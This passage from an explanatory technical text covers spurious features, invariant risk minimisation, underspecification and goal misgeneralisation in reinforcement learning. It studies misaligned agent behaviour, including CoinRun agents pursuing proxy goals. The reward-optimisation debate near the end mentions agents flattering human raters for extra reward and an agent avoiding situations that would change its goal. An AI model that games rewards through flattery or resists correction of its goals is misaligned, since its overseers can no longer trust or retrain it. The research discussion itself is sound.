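subject to the condition that w is the best possible classifier for Φ in every one of them. With the squared or logistic loss, the condition means that a given value of the representation must imply the same average label in every environment.

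In the coloured-digit task, colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, so a representation that keeps only the colour fails the condition. One that keeps only the digit's shape passes, because shape is equally reliable in both environments. A representation that is the same for every input also passes, so the objective must also minimise the loss.

The condition is hard to impose exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. For a network with score f, the practical version minimises the sum over environments of

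R_e(f) + λ·(dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)².

The derivative is zero when making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in that environment. With the squared loss and a score of c times the colour (±1), this happens at c = 0.6 in one environment and c = 0.8 in the other, so no useful value of c works in both. If the score is c times the shape instead, c = 0.5 works in both.

| Coloured digits | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy with colours reversed |
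|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM, practical version | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible classifier that uses only shape | 75% | 75% |

IRM performed nearly as well as the network trained without colour, without anyone having to specify that colour was the problem.

### How the invariance condition fails

The practical penalty can accept predictors that the exact condition would reject. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the coloured digits to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. In their example, shape matches the label 90% of the time, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. With the squared loss, the penalty is zero whenever the average of f² equals the average of f times the label in each environment.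 A predictor that uses only shape, with scores of ±0.8, has zero penalty. A predictor that also uses colour has zero penalty too, if it gives ±0.96 when shape and colour agree and ±0.29, in the direction of the shape, when they disagree.

| Objective | Score for the shape's answer when colour disagrees | Loss in the two training environments | Loss when colour matches only 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
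| Ordinary training | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical version selects the mixed predictor because that predictor has a lower training loss. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) also describes this behaviour. More environments of this kind would not help, because both averages change linearly with how often colour matches the label. A predictor that balances them at two values of that frequency therefore balances them at every value. In this example, the damage is to the network's confidence and not its accuracy, since all three predictors still give the answer that the shape indicates.

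Even the exact condition fails if there are too few environments. Suppose the background has two properties, greenness and brightness, and each equals the label (±1) times some strength, plus independent noise of variance 1. The strengths are 1 and 3 in one environment and 3 and 1 in another. Neither property is invariant, but their sum has a strength of 4 in both environments, so it satisfies the condition. The sum predicts the label with 99.8% accuracy in these environments, but its accuracy falls to 0.2% in a new environment where both correlations reverse.

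A third environment in which the strengths have a different sum would expose this combination. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove the general rule for data of this type when the observations are a linear function of the features. IRM recovers the intended predictor if there are more environments than features whose relation to the label varies. With fewer environments, it relies on some of those features, and a predictor that uses only such features can have a lower training loss than the intended one. Photographs probably have far more of these features than any dataset has environments.

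For nonlinear data, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can nearly satisfy the practical objective and agree with the invariant predictor on almost all the training data, yet behave like an ordinary network in environments that are different enough. A flexible network can follow one rule on the training data and another elsewhere, because the training environments, like any other training data, constrain it only on the inputs they cover.

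### Invariance against ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms under equal conditions by training 45,900 networks on seven image tasks. In each run they held out one domain, such as sketches, and trained on the others. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the held-out domains, and IRM averaged 66.0%. No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point.

On the coloured digits, the result depended on which images were used to choose settings such as the strength of the penalty. With held-out images from the training domains, ordinary training scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. With images from the test domain, the scores were 58.5% and 70.2%. These scores are averages over three choices of test domain, so they are not comparable with the original results. Choosing settings on training-domain images works against IRM when the reversed colours are in the test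 domain, because a classifier that uses colour gets 85% of the training-domain images right and one that uses only shape gets at most 75%. IRM therefore had an advantage only when settings were chosen with test-domain images, which designers would not have, or could use more directly if they did.

*Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) proves more generally that the lowest training loss a model can reach with only domain-invariant features exceeds the lowest loss with all features by at least a fixed amount, which depends on the information that the invariant features leave out. Using only invariant features is worth the higher loss if the discarded correlations will change, but environments that happen to share a correlation don't reveal whether it will.

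IRM still does not beat ordinary training in recent results on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% accuracy for ordinary training, 81.1% for IRM and up to 87.3% for newer methods. The gap between IRM and ordinary training was largest on sketches, where IRM scored 71.1% and ordinary training 77.1%. Such comparisons usually start from pretrained networks, and *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of the task does not address pretraining. If the pretraining data included images similar to those in the test domain, that domain is not really unseen.

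### Pretraining and scale

Pretraining on varied data can make the intended feature more available and also supply counterexamples that a small dataset lacks. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their seed experiment with a larger network that other researchers had pretrained on JFT-300M, a very large image collection. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times, each time from the same pretrained weights. One of their tests was ObjectNet, which contains images of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

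| Measure (standard deviation across runs) | ResNet-50 | Larger pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Accuracy on pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Accuracy on altered-contrast images | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Disagreement between two runs, ordinary images | 16.0% | 6.4% |
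| Disagreement between two runs, ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

The pretrained network was far more accurate under every shift, but its runs still differed much more on shifted images than on ordinary ones. Two of its runs disagreed about four times as often on ObjectNet as on ordinary images, compared with about three times for ResNet-50. All 30 runs shared one pretraining run, so the experiment could not detect variation from pretraining.

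D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 models had nearly equal test scores, between 0.87 and 0.90. To measure reliance on gender, the researchers checked whether each model scored a sentence about a doctor, for example, as more similar to the same sentence about a woman or about a man. They then compared the results for many professions with the share of women in each. The correlation was about 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others, and the pretraining seed had a systematic effect on it, so broad pretraining did not determine whether the models would use this shortcut.

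The content of the training signal may matter as much as the amount of data. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested networks on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. It found that standard image networks mostly followed texture, while networks trained with language guidance shifted markedly towards shape. The experiment used a modified version of TinyImageNet, a small dataset, so it is only weak evidence about large models.

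A model that favours shape may not recognise all kinds of shape well. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested then-leading models on shapes taken from real photographs and placed in artificial scenes. The models did much better on the outlines of recognisable objects than on abstract shapes, while people were nearly perfect on both. One possible explanation is that learning from language favours features that have names. This would help with birds, which captions name, but captions also name lakes, so captions alone do not show whether the bird or the lake should determine the label.

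Nor does more data always help, since in the compression account described earlier only a middle range of dataset sizes favours the robust feature.

### Patterns that people cannot see

The intended features discussed so far are ones a person would recognise. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a feature has to be recognisable to be predictive. They made tiny changes to each ordinary training image until a trained network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled the image with that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

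The new network classified the unaltered images well above chance. In one version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose the new classes at random, so the visible content of the images carried no useful information about the new labels. In another, they replaced each class with a fixed different one, so a network that learned from the visible content would have given wrong answers on the test. The network must therefore have learned from the faint patterns, which must also occur in ordinary images and correlate with their true classes. They call these fragile patterns non-robust features.

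Different networks seem to learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the version of the dataset with fixed class changes. The better an architecture did on the unaltered test images, the more often adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50 also fooled normally trained networks of that architecture. This supports the view that adversarial examples transfer because networks learn the same predictive patterns from the data.

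*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested robust and non-robust features under three types of self-supervised training, in which a network learns from images without labels. Robust features were nearly as useful as ordinary images, but non-robust features were hardly usable. Adversarial examples made for one type of training rarely fooled networks trained in another way. The paper calls non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning they are useful only within one way of training.

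This result limits the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but does not refute their experiment, in which the patterns did predict the labels of new images. A self-supervised network may not learn these patterns because they make up so little of each image that representing them does not help with its training task, however well they predict the label. A feature's usefulness across training methods measures whether those methods can extract it, which is closer to availability than to predictivity.

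A supervised network trained on a dataset built from robust features gains some protection against adversarial changes, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* also found that this protection almost disappeared under the other training methods. Robustness therefore depends on the training method as well as the feature.

These experiments make "spurious" hard to use without explanation. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. The faint patterns' correlation with the label holds on new images from the same source, so it is not spurious there, although an adversary can break it. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the word because many papers apply it to any feature that correlates with the label without causing it. That would include the lung opacity in the earlier X-ray example.

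Even the direction of causation can be unclear. When a writer decides to draw a 7, the intended digit causes the pixels, but the pixels then cause the label that an annotator chooses after looking at them. Arjovsky and colleagues present both views in a dialogue at the end of their paper. The faint patterns are better described by the standard they fail. They predict the recorded labels, but a person would not use them to recognise a dog. They are the wrong features if the designers want a model that relies on what people see, but not if the designers only want correct labels on similar photographs.

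### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Designers sometimes want a model to learn the process that produced its data. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and applied to problems Kepler's rules did not cover. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network trained to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

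A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, a total of 20 billion tokens. Each token stood for one of 7,000 intervals along a coordinate. On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position.

High accuracy isn't enough to tell which features a network uses, so Vafa and colleagues tested how the network generalised from small amounts of new data. They fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the Newtonian state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that represents this state should then make similar predictions for similar states. Their network often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions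 for similar ones.

They also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force and searched for a formula that described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. On five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, one of them proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). The search found the correct law every time when it was applied to a simple method that received the true state and generalised from its two nearest examples, so the task was possible with the right features.

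Part of the difficulty may be that the path of a planet around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the training data contain little information about one of the two masses in the law. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, where both masses affect the motion, and the recovered formula was still wrong, with the force falling exponentially with distance.

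A related pattern appears in the board game Othello. A transformer trained on 20 million games produced legal moves 99.9% of the time. After fine-tuning on random labels for boards, it scored 0.46 at telling apart different boards that allowed the same next moves and 0.63 for other pairs, where 1 is perfect. Treating boards with the same next moves alike doesn't have to increase the loss at that step, though the difference between them matters for predicting later moves.

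The random labels may understate what the network had learned, because they assign unrelated answers to similar boards. On a more natural task, deciding which player had more pieces, the pretrained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one. The pretrained transformer had learned a good deal about the board, even if it did not use the full board for every new task.

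Vafa and colleagues also gave three general-purpose language models from mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) full trajectories and a few force values, and asked them to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and the researchers did not tell the models in the prompt that the values were forces, so it is weak evidence about whether newer models can apply Newton's law when they know it is relevant.

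In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the tokens. Each of the 7,000 intervals starts with its own random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from data that neighbouring intervals are close together. In the published network, the best linear readout of position from these lists had an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud of points, which would make it hard to compute a distance, let alone a force.

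They therefore trained networks on continuous coordinates, with noise added to the earlier positions so that small errors would not build up. Good predictions alone still did not produce Newton's law. What the networks represented depended on how many past positions they could see:

| Past positions available | Readout of force (R²) | Readout of the ellipse's parameters (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
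| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network given a long history of past positions could identify the ellipse and continue it, while one given only two positions had to calculate how the planet would accelerate. The network with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing the more accurate model would have meant choosing Kepler's description.

In their reply, Liu and colleagues solved an easier problem than the original because they gave every star the same pull, so the force depended only on the planet's position. If the stars had different masses, as in the data of Vafa and colleagues, the network would need at least three positions, because two would give the planet's velocity but not the strength of the star's pull.

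Their evidence also comes from linear probes, so it does not establish that the network relies on force. The probe result may simply follow from accurate prediction. Over a short time step, the acceleration is approximately the next position minus twice the current one plus the previous one, divided by the square of the time step. If a linear probe can read all three positions from a network, it can also read the components of the force, however the network arrived at its prediction. Fine-tuning these networks on new tasks, as Vafa and colleagues did, would be a stronger test.

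Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would generalise better to situations unlike its training data. Undisturbed orbits cannot test this, because Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law predict the same paths for them. The predictions would differ if a star passed by, because the planet's path would stop being an ellipse but the law of gravitation would still hold.

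## Correct rewards that leave the intended goal undetermined

A network that predicts orbits receives the right answer for every training example. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives only a reward, a number that rates what happened. The reward can be correct in every training situation and still fit two different goals, just as an undisturbed orbit fits both Kepler's description and Newton's.

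### The policy gradient

An agent's policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The return is the total reward from an attempt, often with later rewards weighted less. Training aims to raise the expected return, but no label shows which action was right, so the agent has to try actions and see what follows.

The update rule comes from a short calculation for a single decision. Let R(a) be the return after action a.

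1. The expected return is the sum over actions of π(a)·R(a).
2. Its gradient with respect to the weights is the sum of R(a)·∇π(a).
3. Since ∇π(a) = π(a)·∇log π(a), this gradient equals the average of R(a)·∇log π(a) over the actions that the agent actually tries.

After each attempt, training can therefore change the weights by

η·R·∇log π(a|s),

where η is the learning rate. This is the policy gradient. It makes the actions that the agent tried more likely in proportion to the return that followed. In practice, a second network called the critic estimates the expected return, and training multiplies the gradient by how far the actual return exceeded the estimate. The policy network is then called the actor. The experiments below mostly use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that also limits how far the policy can move in one round of updates.

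For example, an agent in a corridor might go right with probability 1/(1 + exp(−u)), where u = w_c·c + w_r. The feature c is +1 if a coin lies to the right and −1 if it lies to the left, and w_r is a fixed preference for going right. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 1. If the coin is always on the right during training, the two weights have equal gradients and grow together. If the network also amplifies the fixed preference by a factor of 2, the preference contributes four times as much to u as the coin does, as explained earlier for amplified features. The agent will then go right even when the coin is on the left.

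Levels with the coin on the left would correct this, but more weakly under the policy gradient than under the logistic loss. Let q be the probability that the agent goes left in such a level. With labels and the logistic loss, the gradient from the level would scale with 1 − q. With the policy gradient, it scales on average with q(1 − q), because the agent earns the reward only when it goes left. At q = 0.05, these factors are 0.95 and 0.0475. At q = 0.001, they are 0.999 and about 0.001. The policy gradient therefore barely corrects confident mistakes. PPO usually includes a bonus for randomness, which helps keep q away from zero.

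In all these updates, the reward is a single number that multiplies ∇log π(a|s). The network's existing weights determine which features the update strengthens. Reward affects features only through the behaviour they produce, so two networks that choose the same actions with the same probabilities in every training state have the same expected return, even if one responds to the coin and the other to the wall behind it.

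### Distinctions that the return does not require

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much of an environment an agent can ignore without planning any worse. They consider agents that learn a model of the environment, consisting of its rewards and transition probabilities, and use it to estimate values. A value function v gives each state a number, such as the return the agent can expect from there. For a policy π, planning repeatedly replaces v(s) with the average of

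r(s, a) + γ·v(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount below 1. This is the Bellman update. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose a jump leads to a ledge worth 10 with probability 0.2 and to a pit worth 0 otherwise. A model in which the jump always leads to a platform worth 2 predicts the wrong outcome but the right average value. Adding a second function that assigns 100 to the ledge, 0 to the pit and 4 to the platform exposes the error, because its true average is 20 and the model gives 4.

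As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one. A model with 10 states and 4 actions has 360 free transition probabilities. Grimm and colleagues' bound implies that, with four sufficiently different policies and five independent functions, the set of equivalent models has at most 200 dimensions. With ten independent functions, only the true model remains.

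The same reasoning applies to an agent's features. A representation can merge two states if the difference between them never changes the return under the policies that matter. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents this as an advantage, since ordinary model learning may use capacity on details irrelevant to the task. But the advantage depends on the task staying the same. If a coin always lies at the right end of a level in training, an agent can maximize its return without distinguishing reaching the coin from reaching the end.

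The actor and the critic need to distinguish different things even when they train on the same reward. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor only has to know whether to accept or reject the current part. The critic has to predict the remaining reward, which depends on how many parts are left. If the agent always chooses correctly, a good part and a defective part with the same number of parts left after them have the same value, so the critic can treat them as the same, but the actor still has to tell them apart.

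Garcin and colleagues tested this on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. They trained some agents with one network shared by the actor and critic and others with a separate network for each, then estimated what information each network's features contained. The table gives the PPO results as changes relative to the shared network.

| Information in the features | Separate actor | Separate critic |
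|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action links two successive observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Separation also improved performance, and the separate networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters. The table also shows that the actor gained information about the return, even though it no longer shared a network with the critic. Garcin and colleagues found that the critic had influenced the policy updates so that the agent visited states that revealed more about the return, while the actor extracted about the same fraction of the available information as before. These measurements describe what the features contain, which may differ from what the actor relies on.

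### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), an agent learned to play CoinRun, a Procgen game in which it starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. The coin was always at the right end of the training levels, next to a wall, but Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in the test levels.

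The trained agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one the reward described. An agent that got stuck or fell to its death would instead show a failure of capability. The reward was correct throughout, since the agent always earned it by reaching the coin.

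Placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. Even the agent trained without such levels missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so the coin may have influenced the agent's behaviour somewhat, though much less than the end of the level did.

The agent ran to the right end, so its goal could have been to go right or to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested which by making the wall permeable. In 114 trials, the agent went through every time it reached the wall, which supports the goal of going right. But its critic assigned the highest value to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to that value. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different proxies from the same rewards, and correcting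 the critic alone might not have corrected the agent.

Agents in other environments learned different proxies. In one maze game, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Spreading the cheese over a small region near the corner did not stop the agent from using location. In another maze, the training goal was a yellow line. When the agent later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The designers' intention is less obvious here than with the coin, because "yellow thing" is a reasonable description of the training goal.

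An agent can learn to pursue a proxy that does not match the reward perfectly, as happened in a game with keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

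Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation:

1. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn capabilities that work in new situations. Otherwise the agent may just memorise sequences of actions.
2. Some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training and come apart from it later.

Even under these conditions, the agent might still learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies that use simpler features or give more frequent signs of progress than the intended goal does. For example, an agent finds keys more often than it opens chests. The coin game is thus the reinforcement learning counterpart of the stars and moons.

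Saying that an agent "pursues" a goal requires a way to tell goals from habits. Langosco and colleagues compare how probable a path is under two mixtures, one of agents that each pursue some reward and one of arbitrary fixed policies. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a reward-pursuing agent, compared with 0.07 for a path that got stuck after the start position moved. The calculation quickly becomes intractable as environments grow, and it classifies behaviour without showing whether the network contains anything like a stored goal.

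### Rare levels and worst-case regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why a large and varied training environment may not solve the problem by itself, even if a few random coins can correct the agent. In the paper, a level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does substantially worse on the true goal than the best policy for that goal. Let α be the share of such levels in training, with rewards scaled so that the return in any level lies between 0 and 1.

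A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can lose at most α in average return. If one training level in a thousand has the cheese away from the corner, ignoring the cheese lowers average return by at most 0.001. Training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it stops within ε of the best average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that whenever α ≤ ε, at least one policy within this range is optimal for the proxy in deployment and does badly on the true goal. They do not prove that training will find that policy. The policy it finds depends on its implicit bias. The corridor example suggests that rare levels may have even less influence than their share implies, since q(1 − q) is small once the agent almost always heads for the corner.

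They propose minimax regret training, which aims to minimise a policy's regret on the mixture of levels where that regret is highest. A policy's regret in a level is the best achievable return minus the policy's own return. A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret in any solvable level where the cheese is elsewhere, however rare such levels are.

The guarantee follows if the agent can observe which level it is in. The best policy for each level has zero regret on that level, so a policy that adapts to the level it observes can have zero regret on all of them. The minimax regret is therefore zero, and a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that has regret of at most ε on every level, and so on any mixture of levels in deployment.

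Low regret is a better target here than a high worst-case return. A procedure that looks for the lowest return could choose mazes in which walls enclose the cheese, and the agent would learn nothing from those. Searching for high regret would not select these mazes, because their regret is zero.

In practice, a level-selection procedure has to find the levels with high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such procedures. One samples levels from the training distribution, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. The other also makes small random edits to the levels it keeps. They compared both procedures with ordinary training on a fixed distribution in three grid-world games, varying α from 0.00001 to 0.1.

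With the cheese usually in the corner, ordinary training failed until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares. In a game where the cheese usually lay on a dish, ordinary training succeeded at 1%. In CoinRun, 2% was enough, so the share of counterexamples needed varies by task.

The regret estimates were the weak point. A practical estimator takes the highest return the agent has achieved in a level and subtracts its current average. In the game with keys and chests, distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent seldom achieved a high return by chance and the estimator missed most of the regret. The editing method then did worse than ordinary training. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues computed the exact best return for each maze and gave it to the editing method, the method succeeded in all three games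 at every positive share they tested. Designers of real systems will rarely be able to compute the best return.

When no training level was distinguishing, edits prevented the failure if they could create distinguishing levels and did not help otherwise. The method also assumes that the reward remains correct in these rare levels, which designers are least likely to have checked.

### What reward selects for

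In CoinRun training, an agent would take the same actions whether its goal was to reach the coin, go right or obtain reward. Moving the coin can show whether the agent is seeking the coin or going right, but not whether it is seeking the coin or the reward, because the reward moves with the coin. Some researchers expect that a sufficiently capable agent will end up pursuing reward itself.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against this expectation. The essay defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Its argument concerns policy-gradient methods such as PPO and runs roughly as follows, for a robot whose trainer presses a reward button when it throws away trash:

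1. Reward changes the network's weights. It does not by itself give the agent a goal or a concept of reward.
2. The changes strengthen whatever led to the rewarded actions. For the robot, this is mostly the recognition of trash and the movements that put it in the bin.
3. By the time the robot can understand what the button does, its decisions already depend on trash.
4. A robot with that understanding can predict that pressing the button would make it press the button more and throw away less trash. By its existing goals this is a bad outcome, so it does not press.
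5. Theorems that guarantee a reward-maximising policy assume far more exploration than any real agent does, so they do not rule out this result.

Turner concludes that reward optimisation is possible but is not the default outcome.

An early version of the essay included the second premise, that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but Turner later withdrew it as untrue in general. The corridor agent is a counterexample. When both of its weights are zero, neither feature affects its choice, yet the first reward increases both weights. The update strengthens anything that would have made the action more likely, including features the agent was not using. In deeper networks, though, a feature grows faster the more the network already uses it, as earlier sections described, so the premise may be approximately right for them.

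Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that try to maximise it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training. If the goal is the only red object, for example, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

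Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the published comments that reward and task completion will not always go together. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions because they lead to reward will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, and gradient descent will favour it over time. Incomplete exploration would preserve the task goal only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which Christiano called "an extremely strong condition". He also considered the comparison with people weak evidence, because human brains do much besides learning from reward.

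Steve Byrnes replied that an agent that already cared about the task, and understood its own training, might avoid situations that would change its goal. Lukas Finnveden thought this plausible if pursuing reward differed from doing the task only when an agent seized control of the reward. Finnveden found it less plausible if the two differed slightly in nearly every situation, for example if an agent could almost always earn slightly more reward by working out which answer a human rater would score highest.

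In the corridor calculation, an action that earns extra reward gains probability at a rate proportional to q(1 − q), where q is how often the agent already tries it, so the strength of Turner's argument depends on q. If a robot presses its own reward button in one episode in a million, the factor is about a millionth, and Turner's argument works well. If an agent already flatters its raters in 30% of its answers and they reward it slightly more for doing so, the factor is 0.21, and training will steadily increase the flattery. Even then, the agent could end up pursuing approval or flattering from habit rather than pursuing reward as such. Christiano's objection shows that training will favour behaviour that earns more reward, but several goals can produce that behaviour.

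### When good performance requires a model of the world

So far the return has allowed agents to ignore distinctions. With enough variety in what an agent must do, the opposite holds.

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. A causal model gives the probabilities of events and how they would change if someone intervened. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. To keep making good decisions without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

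The proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose a drug is better than no drug by 3 units of utility in one environment and worse by 1 unit in another. If a fraction x of cases comes from the second environment, the drug is better on average until x reaches 0.75, where 3(1 − x) = x. If we see an optimal agent switch at 0.75, we can infer that the two differences have a ratio of three to one. Richens and Everitt show that enough of these switching points determine the causal graph and its probabilities. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, they determine an approximate model, which may lack weak causal links.

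The assumptions are strong:

- The agent must do well under every local intervention, meaning any change that resets or remaps a variable without reference to the others, and under every mixture of such interventions. It also knows which shift has occurred.
- The utility function is known and does not change.
- The agent's decision does not affect the environment, as in diagnosis or classification. This excludes games like CoinRun.
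- The best decision depends on the environment, and the probabilities do not happen to cancel in a way that hides a variable's effect.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents whose actions do change the environment. The goals vary, while the environment's transition probabilities stay fixed. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can observe all of them and reach any state from any other. The agent receives a goal as input, such as reaching certain states in a certain order. For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

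To extract a transition probability, they give the agent a choice between two bets. It must try an action 100 times, for example, and commit at the start to getting a particular result at most k times or more than k times. If an optimal agent switches from the second bet to the first at k = 30, the probability is about 0.3. For an agent with failure rate δ and a true probability P, the error is at most

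√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.068 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. An agent that only has to reach goals in its next step doesn't need a model, because it can choose the action most likely to work without knowing the probability that it will.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average. Its error fell roughly as 1/√n, as the theory predicts for agents that meet the assumption.

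Later proofs relax the requirements. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) requires success on a smaller set of goals, and covers agents that choose at random and environments that the agent sees only in part. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also allows random choices, and requires low regret only on average over a set of test goals. Nayebi proves that an agent that cannot see the whole state must remember enough to separate histories that lead to different answers on the tests, but it need not separate anything that the tests never distinguish.

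This limit is consistent with value equivalence, in which only the true model remains once the policies and functions are varied enough. It is also consistent with the result that the network predicted orbits without learning Newton's law.

Pursuing a single goal optimally requires much less knowledge of the environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) prove in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that if every possible environment is equally likely at first, learning the optimal policy for one reward gives exactly n·log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions this is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment needs 1,900 separate transition probabilities. The amount is the same for every reward that is not constant across states,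 so it cannot be used to identify which reward the policy is optimal for.

### Whether an accurate model settles the goal

Even if broad competence requires an agent to understand its world, the theorems do not imply that it must also understand what its designers wanted. Richens and colleagues describe a policy, a goal and a world model as three separate things. Any two can help to determine the third, but a model alone leaves both the policy and the goal open. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, while their own method derives a model from a policy and a goal.

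Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result in the other direction, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any utility function over the environment's variables. An agent with such a model could use it to reach either the coin or the wall, and knowing the level better would make it better at reaching both.

The theorems also assume that an agent does well on a stated goal throughout the relevant shifts or tasks, which goal misgeneralisation puts in doubt. The CoinRun agent fails this condition for reaching the coin, because it does badly once the coin moves, but it may meet a similar condition for going right. The 2024 theorem does not cover CoinRun, but the model it recovers includes only variables that affect the utility. This suggests that an agent that does well at going right would have to represent the positions of obstacles, which affect whether it can go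 right, but not necessarily the position of the coin.

An agent that takes its goal as an input can still have this problem, because it has to learn what its instructions refer to. If the instruction "get the coin" appeared only in levels with the coin at the right end, interpreting it as "go to the right end" would fit every training reward, even for an agent that could predict the whole level exactly.

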